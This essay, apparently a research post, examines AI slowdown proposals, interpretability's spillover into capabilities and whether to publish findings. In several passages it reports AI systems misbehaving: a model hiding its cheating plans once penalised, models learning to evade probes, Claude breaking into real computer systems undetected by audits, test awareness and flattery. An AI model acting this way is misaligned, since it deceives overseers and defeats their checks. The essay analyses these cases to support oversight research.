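Exame reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. If these use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and 40%. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a probability of about 50%, though he doesn't know which ones. That range is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling. But companies use different data, and training after the first stage can make a model much more capable without changing its loss, so he recommends combining several measures.

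Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that people will dispute whether a model is safe enough. His objection also applies to a ceiling that companies may pass once their monitoring is good enough, since they would be eager to declare that it is. A cap on computing power requires less judgement about safety, but it doesn't specifically help interpretability unless companies redirect some of the computing power to it.

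Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date or can check when training starts. The complaint is fair, though Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because Anthropic's S-1 mentions a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could compare a company's training plans with the records of what its chips did. To check a waiting period, they would also need to know which model each research agent was using and for what. The hardest part would be separating capability research from safety research, a distinction Anthropic currently makes for itself.

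### Do researchers need newer models?

One objection to slowing down is that interpretability researchers learn from new models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly aware of being tested, and Anthropic could not have studied this awareness in a model that lacked it. Amodei thinks this objection was a good argument against a pause in 2023, when AI systems could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers could make good use of a slowdown now.

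A waiting period can answer the objection more fully because it delays only some uses of a new model. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research from its 14-day rule, so interpretability researchers can study the newest model and use it as an assistant while capability researchers wait. If a new frontier model arrived every 90 days, a 14-day wait would give safety researchers this advantage about 16% of the time, and a 75-day wait would raise that to about 83%. Most other ways of using AI to speed up interpretability help capability research just as much.

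### Is a year or two enough?

Some advocates of slowing down think that Amodei asks for far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) updates his earlier comparison of Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. If AI needs six more generations of models to reach the dangerous level once it starts improving itself, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 84 days.

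Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. This fallback resembles Amodei's security buffer, except that Lifland would turn to it only if negotiations failed.

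Much of their disagreement comes from how much work they think remains. Amodei's 5 to 10 years was an estimate for a reliable scan, whereas Lifland wants high confidence that developers can align AI much more capable than people. If that took 20 years of work at the expected pace and only two years were available, researchers would have to work 10 times as fast. A two-year delay would lower this to five times, which may still be impossible. An eight-year delay would lower it to twice.

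Amodei replies that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first or people to miss out on its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined, since the fear of losing to China would no longer apply.

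The promise to stop depends partly on interpretability. In the same essay, Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can see what it is doing inside. Anthropic's audits have already missed severe misalignment, which the company discovered only after Claude had broken into real computer systems. Until its methods improve, Anthropic could pass the point where it should stop without realizing it.

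## Does interpretability also speed up capabilities?

A slowdown buys less time if interpretability research itself makes AI more capable. An explanation of how a model works can help people check the model, but it can also help them build a stronger one. If a finding saves *a* years of interpretability work and brings very powerful AI forward by *b* years, then

new gap = (work left − *a*) − (time left − *b*) = old gap − (*a* − *b*)

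The gap shrinks only if *a* is larger than *b*. In the earlier example, with eight years of work left and three years to do it, the gap was five years. A finding that saves a year of work and brings AI forward by a month cuts the gap to about four years and one month. If it instead brings AI forward by a year, the gap stays at five years.

*b* includes only the time that developers would not have saved anyway. If another team would have made the same finding three months later, the finding brings AI forward by at most three months.

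### Where the gains could come from

| Route | Best-documented case | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Better architectures | Research on how models continue repeated patterns influenced two new designs, H3 and Hyena | Small models matched the standard design with less compute |
| Cheaper training | Goodfire used probes instead of a large AI model to score a smaller model's corrections | Scoring cost about 90 times less |
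| Debugging | Anthropic traced Claude's unwanted Russian replies to its training data | Researchers found examples that probably caused the fault |
| Targeted retraining | Goodfire trained a model to make fewer false claims | The model alone made 10% fewer |
| Scientific discovery | Goodfire and the company Prima Mente studied a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease | Researchers got a new medical lead, with little bearing on general-purpose AI |

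The Alzheimer's model turned out to rely on the length of DNA fragments, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath. The interview also covers work closer to general AI, in which Goodfire separated the weights a model used for memorising facts from those it used for reasoning. Removing the memorisation weights improved the model's performance on some reasoning tasks.

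Developers clearly want to debug their models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites the April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users excessively, a fault discovered only through users' reports. Developers would like to catch faults like this, but the example doesn't show that interpretability would have caught it.

### How much do H3 and Hyena owe to interpretability?

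The most cited case of spillover starts with Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is part of a model's attention mechanism that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. The paper offered "preliminary and indirect evidence" that these heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The evidence was strong for small models but only correlational for larger ones.

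Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of operations grows with the square of the text's length, *L*. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text and need roughly *L* × log *L* operations. For 65,536 tokens, that is about 4,000 times fewer, although the savings in practice are much smaller. But these models were worse at language, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why.

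The researchers who designed H3, a new model layer, used a test from research on induction heads. A model reads a string of symbols containing a special marker, and when the marker appears again, the model has to repeat the symbol that followed it the first time. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%. The researchers concluded that the existing models couldn't remember what followed an event or compare distant tokens. They designed H3 to do both, and it also scored 100%.

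They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Transformer, with attention throughout | 20.6 |
| Older state space layer | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Older layer plus two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, which suggests that the induction test had identified a real weakness. But H3 beat the transformer only when combined with two attention layers, and the older layer, which had failed the induction test, did nearly as well with the same help, improving on the transformer by 0.8 points compared with H3's 1.0. Besides the induction test, Fu and colleagues used a memory test from 2016 and ideas from a form of attention that needs less computation, and they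 devoted much of their paper to running the calculation faster on chips.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, built on H3 and used a larger set of small tests, which they described as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. Their design matched a transformer of 335 million parameters with 20% less training compute. If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold each year, as Amodei estimated, a 20% saving is worth

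ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.16 years

or about two months of ordinary progress. That assumes the saving would hold for frontier models. Neither paper could show this, since the largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters and Hyena's language models had under a billion.

The induction-heads paper therefore deserves some of the credit, mainly for giving architecture researchers a way to screen designs using little compute before training a large model. If it deserves a quarter of the credit, it brought AI forward by about two weeks at most. Safety researchers who debated the case in 2023 couldn't name any interpretability finding that had improved a state-of-the-art model.

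### Goodfire's intentional design

The induction-heads paper was not meant to improve architectures, but Goodfire wants to use interpretability to shape training. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, calls this "intentional design". The aim is to control what a model learns from each training example.

One example can teach several things at once. If a text does arithmetic in pirate slang, a model that trains on it gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire separates the two lessons with sparse autoencoder features:

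effect on a feature = average over tokens of (the feature's activation × the overlap between its direction and the training update)

In a model with only two dimensions, arithmetic might be the direction (1, 0) and pirate slang (0, 1), each with an activation of 1. An update of (3, 4) would then have an effect of 3 on arithmetic and 4 on slang. Goodfire reports that simply deleting the 4 and training on (3, 0) fails, because the model can still learn the slang through other parts of the network. It says that other algorithms succeed, but the essay doesn't describe them in enough detail for outsiders to test.

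The hallucination experiment, which Goodfire has published in full, is narrower. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web to label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma for high scores.

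False claims fell by 58%, but most of that came from running the probes while the model wrote its answers:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training made the model less likely to make false claims | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its answer made the model more careful in the rest of it | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with false claims directly | 13 |

The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections each time and used the probes to choose among them. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and with corrections inserted in its answers achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. A customer who received the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction.

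After training, the model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not achieve this result by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks also hardly changed. But Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so its mistakes could have affected both. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

The lower cost may matter more for capabilities than the drop in false claims. Over 300 training steps, scoring with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks such as maths and programming, where a program can check the answer. Cheap scores for tasks that no program can check would help companies train models for many other kinds of work. Prasad and colleagues suggest targeting flattery and long-winded code next,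 so the method could easily become a general tool for improving products.

### What happens when developers train on the check

Machine-learning researchers keep some examples, called the test set, out of training because a model can do well on examples it trained on without learning anything general. Amodei thinks interpretability should be the test set for alignment, with ordinary alignment methods as the training set. Training directly on interpretability results would destroy their independence as a test, and repeatedly using them to decide what to change would also erode it, though much more slowly.

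Consider a developer whose scan has found a flaw and who retrains the model until the scan comes back clean. In each round, retraining has a chance *r* of removing the flaw and a chance *h* of merely hiding it from the scan. Then

chance that a clean scan conceals the flaw = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

The chance is 25% if *r* is 30% and *h* is 10%, and 75% if the two are reversed. Extra rounds make a clean scan more likely but not more trustworthy.

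The danger depends on whether a model learns more easily to behave better or to evade the scan. The Cognitive Revolution describes an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat. Cheating fell at first and then returned, but the model no longer wrote down its plans. McGrath accepts that the crudest way of training on a probe, which adjusts the model's weights directly to lower the probe's reading, fails in the same way. The model's activations shift to where the probe cannot detect them.

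Prasad and colleagues tried to make evasion harder by running the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy read the trained model's text, so the trained model could influence the score only through the words it wrote. The probes ranked corrections equally well when the researchers later ran them on the trained model's own activations. McGrath adds that when the team trained for too long, the model began to write incoherently before it learned to fool the probes. He also mentions a study by the research group FAR AI, published days later, in which some set-ups taught models to evade probes. Inaccurate probes put less pressure on models to change their behaviour.

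Hallucinations are a favourable case because a web search can reveal that a model has fooled the probe. Nobody has an equivalent check for deception. Balsam does not recommend using these techniques to make models less deceptive, and McGrath would not yet use them on a frontier model. He would first want auditing games to show that auditors do at least as well on models trained this way. These limits are sensible, and they make Goodfire's position closer to Amodei's than it first appears.

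For the longer term, Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a company can use slower, more thorough tools for a single check before release. Suppose a model that passes one scan still has a 25% chance of a hidden flaw. If a second tool that detects 80% of hidden flaws also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. If the second tool shares much of the first one's weakness and detects only 20%, the chance falls only to 21%. Goodfire acknowledges that tools based on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts cannot be fully independent.

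Critics of intentional design doubt that people can safely choose which lessons a model learns from a training update, because that would require interpreting every lesson correctly. If people miss one, training could push the unwanted behaviour into parts of the model that nobody understands. This objection is serious for a hidden motive but hardly matters for behaviour that anyone would notice, such as using pirate slang.

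This question is now somewhat urgent in practice because Goodfire has agreed to examine OpenAI's models during training. Goodfire's check would lose only a little independence if its researchers found a fault and OpenAI removed the bad data that caused it, but far more if OpenAI rewarded the model for activations that looked harmless. OpenAI could guard against both losses by having another assessor do the final check with methods that its training teams had never used.

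### Should researchers publish what they find?

In 2023, partly because of H3, safety researchers began to debate whether to publish mechanistic interpretability findings at all. Supporters of openness argued that the problem needs many people, who can't build on work they never see. They said publishing also attracts newcomers, helps academics build careers and exposes mistakes. They added that beginners worry far too much about advancing capabilities, which a first project is very unlikely to do.

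Those who favoured restraint pointed out that nobody can withdraw an idea once it is public, and that most machine-learning researchers who read it will be trying to improve models. Developers could also train against a published test for deception. Interpretability had done little for capabilities so far, but this didn't reassure them, since it might only have been because the research wasn't yet good enough to be much use to anyone. A few findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a series of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

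One proposal was to widen the audience according to the risk, from trusted colleagues to safety researchers to the whole field. In rough terms, a finding is worth publishing if

months of interpretability work saved for others > chance of speeding up AI × months by which AI would arrive sooner

If publishing a result would save other researchers two months but has a 2% chance of bringing AI forward by a year, the expected speedup to AI is about a quarter of a month, and the team should publish. If the chance is 20%, the expected speedup is 2.4 months, which is more than the time saved, so the team should not publish. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, but a new probe for deception is plausibly like the first case, and a method that makes training much cheaper is plausibly like the second.

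Restraint has proved hard to organise. Its supporters wanted a network of researchers who would share findings freely and promise not to use them for capabilities, but in practice secrets mostly stay within single organisations. Goodfire published its hallucination method in detail but has held back some of its other work on intentional design, for what McGrath says are both commercial and safety reasons. He argues that if a line of research turns out to be dangerous at the last step, a company that has already published every earlier step can't take them back. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether safety or profit explains a particular decision to withhold work. No leading AI company seems to have published a rule for deciding which interpretability findings to withhold.

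Publishing openly is probably still the better default, because the field has so often relied on results that failed when others checked them. The case for publishing negative results is especially strong. When OpenAI published its experiment on penalising written plans, it warned other developers about a mistake they might have made and gave them little help in building stronger models.

### What customers will pay for

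Commercial value attracts money and staff to the field, as Goodfire's funding shows. Balsam says the company's contracts start at seven figures. Its products include safeguards that monitor a model while it runs, so training methods that made models harder to monitor would damage its business.

But customers mostly pay for a model that works better, which steers research towards improving products. The way a company measures progress can also steer its research. Goodfire sees intentional design as a good test of interpretability, because researchers can measure whether their tools make training produce the results they want. This test would expose useless tools, but it favours tools that are good at changing models, which may not be those that are good at auditing them.

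Goodfire denies that it is trying to build superintelligence through AI that improves itself. It hopes to learn from specialised scientific models, and that work poses little risk of speeding up general AI. Its training methods might speed it up, though, because other companies could apply them to general-purpose models whatever Goodfire intends.

### Choosing projects that favour oversight

A funder can start by asking who would use a result first, and whether a company would pay for it anyway. Many companies already fund work on improving architectures and reducing hallucinations. Fewer fund work that only helps auditors, so an extra dollar there probably adds more to *a* and less to *b*.

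| Project | Likely first users | Sensible approach |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting sabotage that a model never writes about | Auditors | Fund it, and publish how often the method succeeds |
| Tracing a harmful habit to its training data | Auditors and developers | Fund it, and keep a different method for the final check |
| Rewarding better behaviour with probes | Developers | Try it on small models, with auditing games before and after |
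| Explaining why one architecture learns faster than another | Capability researchers | Leave it to others unless auditors clearly need it |

Projects about a model's motives, or its awareness of being tested, usually pass this test more easily than general research on how networks learn. But a funder who supported only narrow projects would miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for, which is the best reason to keep funding some open-ended research. Its results are harder to classify in advance, so the funder and the researchers could agree at the start that the team will have an outsider review any finding that might make training cheaper before publishing it.
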